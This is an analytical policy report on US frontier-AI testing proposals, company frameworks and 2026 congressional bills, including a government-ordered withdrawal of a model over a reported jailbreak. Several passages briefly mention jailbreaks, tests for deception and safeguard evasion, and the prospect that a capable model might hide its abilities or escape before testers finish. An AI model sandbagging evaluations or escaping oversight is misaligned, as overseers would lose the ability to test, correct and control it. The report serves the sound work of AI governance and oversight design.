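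Earlier access for partners might have helped. Amazon had a report ready within days of the launch, so it might have found the flaw beforehand if it had received the finished version of Fable in May. The June order allows this kind of access, but partners would need to test the version with its final safeguards. They would have learned little about how well Fable's safeguards worked from testing only Mythos, which had fewer.

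A process also needs a rule for flaws found after release, since there will always be some. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to judge how serious a jailbreak is. The criteria are how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two criteria. It might score high on the others, because asking a model to fix some code is easy. The first criterion should probably count most, because removing one model protects hardly anybody if weaker models on the market can do the same thing.

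Developers should not be the only judges of how serious a flaw is. CAISI could have tried the reported technique on Fable and several competing models, probably within a few days. If Anthropic's account was right, the government could then have set the company a deadline to fix the flaw and left the model online. If Sacks was right that the flaw could make a cyberweapon work, withdrawing Fable might have been justified, but Anthropic would have known why and what it had to fix. A settled process would probably have prevented the ban if the flaw was as minor as the published evidence suggests.

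The framework finished in August does not provide this protection. It is voluntary, and the leaked terms do not specify what the government may do after a bad result. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined procedure for switching off a model, which would bind officials as well as companies. Until Congress does so, a developer could complete the full 30-day review and still receive an export-control letter the day after launch.

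## AI companies' proposals for mandatory testing

In the summer of 2026, three leading American developers proposed rules for testing their own most powerful models. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June. Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June, together with Amodei's essay. On 14 July, Hassabis proposed a standards body for the whole industry in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. All three plans would have outsiders test frontier models, but they differ over whether anyone except the developer could stop a release.

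| | Anthropic | Hassabis | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Those that train models above 10^25 FLOP and also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Any whose model reaches set scores on a group of benchmarks | Those with "the most capable" models; no figure |
| Tester | The developer and an independent evaluator | An industry-funded standards body, with federal agencies | CAISI |
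| Timing | Regularly, with no fixed period before release | Up to 30 days before release | Before release, within a legal deadline |
| After a bad result | Fines, bans on further releases or limits on use, depending on what lawmakers choose | No release in the United States, once the test is mandatory | CAISI recommends changes and the developer decides |

### Anthropic's thresholds and four dangers

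Anthropic's compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, so it would probably cover the leading Claude models that Kaplan put below 10^26 FLOP. The spending test fills another gap in those laws by applying the full duties to a start-up with no sales that trained a large enough model and spent $1.2 billion a year on research. A company that spent $300 million and earned $100 million would have no duties under the proposal, whatever its model could do. Anthropic wants an agency to review these criteria every year, and thinks a capability threshold may make sense later. But it does not propose a power like the EU's to designate individual models below the threshold.

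A covered developer would have to publish a risk report at least every six months on all the models it offers to customers and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. The report would therefore include the capable smaller models that the state laws' release reports leave out.

The duties cover the same four dangers as Amodei's essay: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic chose dangers that could do severe, hard-to-reverse harm and that AI could plausibly make possible soon. Automated research is included because a model that did most of the work of building its successor might make it much better at hacking before testers had prepared harder tests. OpenAI's list also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A short list leaves out some dangers, but it guards against political tests like China's.

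### What Anthropic's evaluator and agency could do

Each covered developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator regularly, starting within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, have access to the developer's most capable models and question the company. It would then publish a review of the developer's reasoning and redactions, and state any disagreement about the level of risk. It could also criticise how the developer had treated it, as long as it disclosed no confidential information. Its job would be broader than that of an Illinois auditor, who mainly checks whether a company kept its own promises.

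The framework sets no waiting period before release. If an evaluator reviewed a developer's report in January and the developer released a much stronger model in March, the first independent opinion of that model might not appear until July. The developer would have to publish its own test results at launch, but nobody outside the company would necessarily have checked them.

Anthropic firmly recommends fines for skipping an evaluation, failing to publish a safety framework or failing to report an incident. The fines would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue. On blocking a model, it offers lawmakers a set of options. An agency could act if:

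- the developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place

Lawmakers could combine these grounds with weaker or stronger remedies. Under a weak remedy, the agency would have to sue the developer and could ask only for a fine. Under a strong one, the agency could block the developer's further releases or restrict a model already in use without going to court first, and the developer would have to sue to overturn the order.

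Anthropic suggested that the agency should never act on its own view of the danger. This would have ruled out a ban like the one on Fable 5, for which the government published no evaluation. But if officials thought an evaluator had missed a serious danger, they could challenge only its qualifications or access, not its conclusion. The last ground also refers to models "as deployed", so a court might decide that the agency could not act until after release.

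Amodei's essay is firmer than the framework. He writes that the release of a model that fails to meet high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed", while the framework says there is "much room for debate" about how to do this and that lawmakers could begin with a lighter approach. He would require third-party testing of models above a compute threshold and does not mention a revenue or spending test. He also warns that governments may need harsher measures if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

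A legislature could adopt the mildest options in Anthropic's framework and still claim to have followed the company's advice. Under the framework, a developer could release a model unless somebody established a violation, whereas an aircraft maker needs approval first.

### A standards body paid for by the industry

Hassabis modelled his standards body on FINRA, which writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. Like FINRA, the AI body would get most of its money from the industry, partly because large-scale tests need expensive staff and computing. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

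The body would choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model and update them as AI improved. The definition would cover highly capable models trained with little compute, wherever the developer was based and whether or not the weights were published. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. But if the body kept raising the required scores, a model could lose its frontier status while it was still dangerous, as with any moving threshold.

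The tests would cover models' cyber and biological abilities, deception, and attempts to get around safeguards. The developers would help design them at first. Later the body would write its own secret tests, so that companies could not train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would submit models voluntarily until the tests had proved "effective and robust". After that, a model would have to pass before its release in the United States. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted a clear and precise plan for making the tests mandatory. Without a legal deadline, companies that disliked the tests could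 keep arguing that the tests were not ready.

The idea had unusually wide support. Kahn lists Musk, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and even David Sacks among those who praised it, and Altman called it thoughtful. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar body. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop that plan, which would have put the body under the SEC.

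A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. In September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to set up their standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for pre-release tests and incident reports, and certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies have not said how it would enforce any of this.

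FINRA has power mostly because brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to it. Without a law requiring AI developers to join the new authority, a developer that disliked its tests could refuse to join.

Even with legal backing, FINRA has a mixed record. Kahn cites SLCG Economic Consulting's review of FINRA's first year with the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". SLCG found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label, and FINRA had applied it to none. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it is not neutral, but a former head of enforcement at FINRA has also said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply.

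### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

OpenAI's blueprint would make a CAISI evaluation mandatory for the most capable models, once CAISI had enough staff and equipment. CAISI would examine what a model could do, how well its safeguards worked and how much risk remained. It could recommend changes but not approve or block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response.

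This would put some pressure on a developer. If CAISI found that a model gave real help with a biological weapon and the company released it unchanged, customers, insurers and courts would know. OpenAI also proposes keeping developers liable for severe harm and barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that nobody has properly evaluated. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that analysed the blueprint clause by clause, accepts that disclosure and liability are workable for most risks, but considers them weakest for catastrophes because damages paid afterwards cannot undo the harm.

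The blueprint also lets a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI misses the deadline. Suppose the deadline is 30 days, each evaluation takes 20 and CAISI has two teams. If four companies submit models on the same day, CAISI would finish testing two on day 20 and the other two on day 40, but the developers of the second pair could release them on day 30. The institute points out that the rule therefore constrains developers least when CAISI is busiest. It suggests replacing automatic permission with a limited extension, which would need to be ten days in this example.

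CAISI may also take a long time to be ready for the job. Kahn reports that its director resigned in July after about three months, amid a struggle inside the administration over which agencies should lead on AI.

OpenAI wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. In Lehane (2026), *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, the company's chief global affairs officer argues that a patchwork of state laws would take resources away from safety, especially at small companies. Anthropic would let Congress override state law only if the federal regime is at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and only on the functions that the regime covers. The institute warns that Congress could cancel the state laws years before CAISI could do its part, leaving neither in force.

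### Licensed private regulators

Amodei would accept either a government tester or what he calls a "regulatory markets" approach. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, first set out this idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government would require each AI company to buy supervision from a private regulator. These regulators would compete for customers, but each would need a government licence and have to achieve results the government sets.

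In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark argue that private regulators would compete on method and price, not on how much safety they deliver, because they would all have to meet the same government target. For example, the government might decide that no released model may give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. One regulator might rely on red-teaming and another on continuous monitoring of how people use the model, and a company could choose the cheaper or less disruptive method. The government could suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that failed to meet the target.

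This arrangement would let specialists change their methods faster than an agency can rewrite its rules. The government would still need enough expertise to judge the results and make the threat of revocation credible. For a bank, the government could check a published figure, such as how many consumers can get credit, but for a rare catastrophe it may have no results to count for many years.

A careful regulator whose clients had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year would have about a 99 per cent chance of a clean record after ten years. A careless one whose clients had a one-in-100 chance would still have about a 90 per cent chance, so officials could learn little from either record. They would have to retest some of the models themselves, or give the regulators models with known flaws and see which ones found the flaws.

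How regulators are paid also affects how thoroughly they check for unsafe conduct. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses a game-theory model in which private regulators and AI companies adapt to each other's behaviour. It warns against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe conduct, because companies learn to behave just well enough to avoid detection, which leaves regulators little reason to improve their methods. It recommends that the government reward regulators by default and withhold the reward from any that miss something they should have found. The government would still need its own way to find what regulators had missed.

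### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A company that can choose its evaluator has a reason to look for a lenient one, a practice Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". If one of four licensed evaluators is much less demanding than the others, every developer can hire that one. Anthropic suggests that an agency rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning and, at least in the most serious cases, assign highly rated ones to developers at random. Random assignment alone would reduce a developer's chance of getting the lenient evaluator to one in four, and the ratings might exclude that evaluator. But this requires several good evaluators, and there are still very few.

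An evaluator paid by a developer may hesitate to criticise it, even if the developer did not choose the evaluator. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. Nguyen was formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser.

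Anthropic's remedy is to pay evaluators from a common fund, financed by either the government or the industry. If an evaluator gets half of its $4 million annual income from one developer, a harsh report could cost it $2 million a year. If five developers pay into a fund that somebody else distributes, none of them can punish the evaluator alone. But all five could still agree to pay less, so a law should fix the contributions. Hassabis's standards body has a similar weakness. Developers could not look for a more lenient tester, because there would be only one, but it would depend on the whole industry for funding.

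Nguyen and colleagues propose that AI companies pay for shared testing tools, but not for the standards that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Institutions with a record of public service would carry out the evaluations. Companies would promise several years of funding and access to their models, including unreleased ones, in the same agreement, so that they could not quietly withdraw either one. This is the most thorough of the remedies because secure funding is of little use to evaluators who can't get access to the model.

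Nguyen and colleagues do not want to rely on a tester's board to protect its independence. FINRA's rules give public members more board seats than industry members, but critics worry that public members can develop conflicts of interest over time. Anthropic suggests a waiting period before evaluators can take jobs with developers.

The Institute for Security and Technology questions whether the United States needs a private market for testing. Governments usually license private assessors when there are too many products for officials to examine, and the institute counts only about five frontier developers. Government testers would not depend on developers for pay and would have easier access to the classified information some tests require. With so few companies, government testing is probably the quickest way to get independent tests, although recent White House pressure on CAISI shows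 that official testers need protection from politicians too. Anthropic also hopes a government agency could eventually do the evaluator's job.

Developers may have to hire auditors before anybody has settled these questions. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that SI Force, Trump's White House AI task force, has given them until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

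### Rules that suit the companies

Critics suspected the companies' motives from the start. When Amodei published his essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its own dominance or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. An analyst quoted by Kahn called Hassabis's plan a "self-serving roadmap". In September Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Gomez does not dispute the need for guardrails but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect.

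Amodei answers the marketing charge by saying that people worry about AI because its risks are real, and that he has a duty to be open about them. He argues that Anthropic now wants binding rules, after hesitating over SB 1047, because the risks in 2023 and 2024 were too unclear to write good tests into law. He adds that Anthropic had learned from its own voluntary policy that requirements of little value can take up 95 per cent of the effort of complying. This reasonably explains the change, but it does not answer the charge about dominance.

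The companies answer that charge by pointing to their exemptions. Hassabis would exempt all models below the frontier, and OpenAI's blueprint says the rules should not lock "today's industry structure into law". The Institute for Security and Technology replies that OpenAI asserts this protection without explaining how it would work. The tests would be a "tollbooth" for a start-up just when it was ready to compete at the frontier, and the blueprint does not specify where that point is or who pays. The criticism is weaker against Anthropic's plan, because $5 million for continuous outside audits would be 1 per cent of AI revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year from it.

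Each plan nevertheless suits the company that proposed it. OpenAI would keep the final decision on releasing its models. Google would help design the first tests it had to take. Anthropic already had the kind of safety framework it wants to require. It has also been in conflict with the administration, and its proposed limits on officials' discretion would protect it. These advantages don't make the proposals wrong, and some of the proposals would be costly for the companies making them. The fines Anthropic proposes, for example, would rise with its own worldwide revenue. But lawmakers have good reason to look most closely at the parts that burden the proposer least.

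The companies' most lasting influence may come through the tests. OpenAI proposes that CAISI work with frontier developers on methods for measuring automated AI research, and use figures the developers supply. The institute warns that a neutral law based on benchmarks written by the industry would in effect be an industry regime. Testers need developers' help because most of the experts work for the developers. The institute therefore wants the methods published and validated by outsiders, a public body to make the final decisions, and former company employees to stay out of decisions in which they have a conflict of interest.

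Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, fears the opposite problem, a regulator that the White House controls, and prefers independent standards and audits. But the authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would not be independent in Gomez's sense, because it would test the companies that set it up. A statute could give smaller developers and the public a say in its rules, and stop the largest companies from leaving when they disliked a result.

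## Bills in the US Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed at least eight laws on frontier AI and passed none. The proposals range from outside audits to a ban on the most capable systems. Most would let the government stop a dangerous model in some circumstances, but few would require testing every frontier model before release.

One of the earliest bills was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to start standard tests, some of them classified, for dangers such as loss of control. According to ObjectSecurity, a security company, a developer could not deploy a model without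 meeting the programme's obligations, and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. Developers would therefore have to take part in the programme, but not necessarily pass its tests.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed his voluntary testing order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year to publish safety frameworks, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times the maximum Congress allowed it in 2024 (FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new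 federal AI governance framework*). In return, states would have lost, for three years, the power to regulate the development of AI models.

Industry, civil society and labour groups all objected to the bipartisan bill, the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought that, as written, its override of state law made it worse than no bill.

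On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill drawn from the draft, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It leaves out the draft's sections on CAISI and whistleblowers and gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The text, in U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers into three tiers:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
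|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report with each new frontier model; reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | A published safety framework; a yearly audit; registration; regular reports on risks from internal use |
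| Very large | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period | Continuous assessment by a licensed private organisation, which reports at least every six months |

Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts about five companies in the top tier. The post also credits the bill with closing the "Ilya loophole", named after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence has plenty of capital but no revenue. The June draft would have let such a company train a frontier model without any of these duties.

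The bill closes only part of that loophole. A company has to meet both financial tests to enter a higher tier, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, where it would not need a framework or an audit. Anthropic's proposal avoids this by requiring a company to meet either the revenue test or the spending test, not both.

A more serious flaw is that the Under Secretary must review the compute threshold at least every two years but may only raise it. Under the bill, the thresholds should cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and the Under Secretary should account for more efficient algorithms. But greater efficiency is mainly a reason to lower a compute threshold, which only Congress could do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 are already below the threshold, so even the estimate of five companies may be too high.

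### Audits and assessments

The yearly audit of a large developer resembles the one in Illinois, which checks whether a company keeps its own promises. The federal audit would be somewhat stricter because the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

The assessment of a very large developer goes further. A licensed "independent verification organisation" would judge whether the company's framework, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, including for models that only its staff use. The expected benefits of a model would have to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with expected benefits of $100 billion could pass despite a one-in-100 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $10 billion. An aviation regulator would not accept that reasoning, and nobody can estimate the expected benefits or losses well.

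The developer would choose and pay its assessor, but the bill has several protections against leniency. An assessor must prove its independence from the industry to get a licence. It must send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, and officials can demand the unredacted version and supporting documents. The government must revoke an assessor's licence if models it verified turn out to be unsafe, unless the assessor had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the warning. However, the bill protects assessors from almost all lawsuits after a catastrophe. Few firms might accept the work without this protection, but it leaves the risk of losing their licence as the main reason for assessors to be strict.

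AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, praised the auditing provisions in a statement published by Capitol Releases. After a bad report, the developer has 14 days to tell the assessor what it has done or intends to do in response. The provisions' main weakness is that the bill contains no specific penalty for rejecting the assessor's advice, although the Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

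### Who could stop a release under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act does not require anyone outside the company to test a model before release. The developer can publish its report on launch day, and the next six-monthly assessment might come months later. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment after a major change, but the bill doesn't require the developer to delay the release until that assessment is finished.

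The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An assessor that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill defines catastrophic harm at the same scale as the state laws do.

Before the Secretary issues a provisional order, the company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. Once the order is issued, the company has ten days to request a hearing, at which the government must justify the order. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To continue it, the Secretary must make a written finding of the facts and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding. Violations carry penalties of up to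 $10 million a day, and wilful ones can bring ten years in prison.

The government had no such procedure when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June. Under the bill, Congress would have received a copy of the order and its basis within three days. But the bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until a final one replaces it. Fable was offline for 19 days, and a provisional order of that length could end before any judge examined the evidence.

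The bill also makes these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not prevent another export-control letter, because an official could give a different reason, such as a lesser threat to national security. Both this protection and the emergency power apply only to models above 10^26 operations, so the Secretary could not use the power against a smaller model, however dangerous.

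### The Senate draft and the kill switch bill

A group of senators has discussed a broader power, which would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report of talks led by John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (who chairs the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat). Under their draft, a developer could challenge the government's decision in federal court. The draft would also give developers a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks.

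Like SB 1047's "reasonable care", a duty of care can cover new dangers without an amendment but leaves companies unsure what they must do. The senators had also not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. The draft would cover models with "the most advanced capabilities", but the senators had published no text by mid-September, so nobody outside the talks could tell which models that included.

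The House "kill switch" bill would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in emergencies such as a loss of control. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, days after news of the break-in at Hugging Face. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports maximum penalties of $2 million a day for lacking the switch and $20 million a day for disobeying an order. CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

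A shutdown power is useful regardless of test results, because some failures will appear only in use. But someone has to notice the failure first, and California alleges that OpenAI did not notice its own failure in July. A developer also cannot switch off copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

The two House bills also conflict. The FRONTIER Act voids any other federal power to restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk unless the law granting that power expressly refers to the Act's emergency section. If Congress passed both bills without such a reference, a company could argue that a Homeland Security order to shut down a model over such a risk was unenforceable.

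### A ban, or no new duty

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think audits and tests are not enough. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw AI that far exceeds human ability and any system with at least one listed "precursor" trait. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

The best argument for a ban is that testers can only examine a model that already exists. The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, and a much more capable model might hide its abilities or escape before testers had finished. If so, even an evaluator with the power to block a release would act too late. But a ban would probably still require testing, because somebody must decide whether a system has a forbidden trait. The definition also matters more under a ban, because one that is too broad makes a useful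 product illegal, while a threshold set too low in a testing law only makes a company run some unnecessary tests. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

At the other extreme, some want no new federal duty. In its early 2026 legislative framework, the White House told Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies. The June order fits this view, since it gives the government 30 days with a model and earlier versions would have given it 90, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

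Voluntary testing can start quickly and does not depend on Congress writing a good definition of a frontier model. It also avoids giving officials a permanent licensing power that they could abuse. Voluntary testing was easier to defend before the Fable 5 ban, which showed that companies can face compulsory restrictions without a testing statute. The administration has since moved away from the voluntary approach too, by setting a deadline for developers to hire outside auditors. Hashim and colleagues even say that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

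### Overriding state law

Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws on a subject. A federal floor lets states add stricter rules, while a ceiling does not. The June draft set a temporary ceiling on all state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The July bill's ceiling is narrower but has no expiry date. It covers state rules on disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. States could still apply laws that do not single out AI developers, so California could probably continue its public nuisance claim against OpenAI.

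Supporters of a single federal rule say that different state rules are hardest on small firms. Ball's model statute makes this argument for start-ups and open-source developers in particular. Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsors, says the bill would apply only to a "handful of companies" and spare start-ups (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The effect on five hypothetical companies shows how far this is true:

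| Company | Present state laws | FRONTIER Act of July |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up that builds on other firms' models | No duties | No duties |
| Laboratory with no revenue and $5 billion in spending; model of 2 x 10^26 FLOP | Light duties | Lowest tier |
| Growing developer with $100 million in revenue and $500 million in spending each year; model of 2 x 10^26 FLOP | Light duties | Large tier |
| Leading developer with $20 billion in revenue and $15 billion in spending each year; model of 2 x 10^26 FLOP | Full duties | Very large tier |
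| The same leading developer, if its largest model took 9 x 10^25 FLOP | No duties | No duties |

The ordinary start-up would gain nothing from preemption, because the state laws already exempt it. The growing developer would deal with one regulator instead of three, but it would also need a framework and a yearly audit. The $2.9 million estimated for tests and paperwork under SB 1047 would be about 0.6 per cent of the developer's annual spending, so it could afford the change.

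Preemption would matter more if states began to set different thresholds. If ten states each required a separate $300,000 audit, the total of $3 million would be 3 per cent of the growing developer's revenue and 0.015 per cent of the leading company's. Worrying about future differences is reasonable, but it is a weak objection to current state laws because the states have mostly copied one another so far.

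Opponents think Congress would replace working state laws with weaker federal ones. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The federal bills are stronger on penalties, at least. A large developer that skipped its audit for 90 days could owe $90 million under the FRONTIER Act, because each day counts as a separate violation, whereas state penalties are capped at $1 million to $3 million per violation.

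The wording of the July bill gives the opponents a better argument. Its ceiling applies to state rules about any "AI model", not only those above 10^26 operations. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 operations to catch efficient models, the federal law would override the change without imposing any duties on those models. The Under Secretary could widen this unregulated range by raising the federal threshold, but only a new act of Congress could narrow it. A federal floor would avoid this problem, though it would create some duplication for the few companies large enough to be affected.

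### The bills after the midterm elections

Democrats won the midterm elections in November, and Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings once the party takes back Congress in January. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills, but the committees have to start over.

By 4 December, three plans had replaced the summer's proposals at the centre of the debate. In the House, Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. The new version relies on licensed private assessors and sets no binding federal safety standards. She is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not formally joined it. The other House plan is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on 19 November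 and then a discussion draft. In the Senate, the Democrat Adam Schiff has proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

SAFE comes closest to direct government testing. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before staff or customers used them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would let it ban fully automated research. Most of the act would take effect 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, the main rules would start in September 2028. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately.

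All three plans would give the government power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Six months earlier, preemption of state laws had been part of the bargain that brought Republicans into the House talks. Without it, Democrats may find it harder to win the many Republican votes they would need to overcome a Senate filibuster or a presidential veto.

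The other proposals stand as follows:

| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Referred to two House committees on 23 July; Trahan has since revised it |
| Great American AI Act | Still a discussion draft; the FRONTIER Act took over its rules for frontier developers |
| Senate negotiators' draft | No published text when Reuters reported on it in September |
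| Kill switch bill | Introduced in July; not law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September; not law |

Casar said in November that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress. SAFE would let CAISI restrict the same activity by regulation, so the two camps are closer on this point than they appear from their bills' titles.
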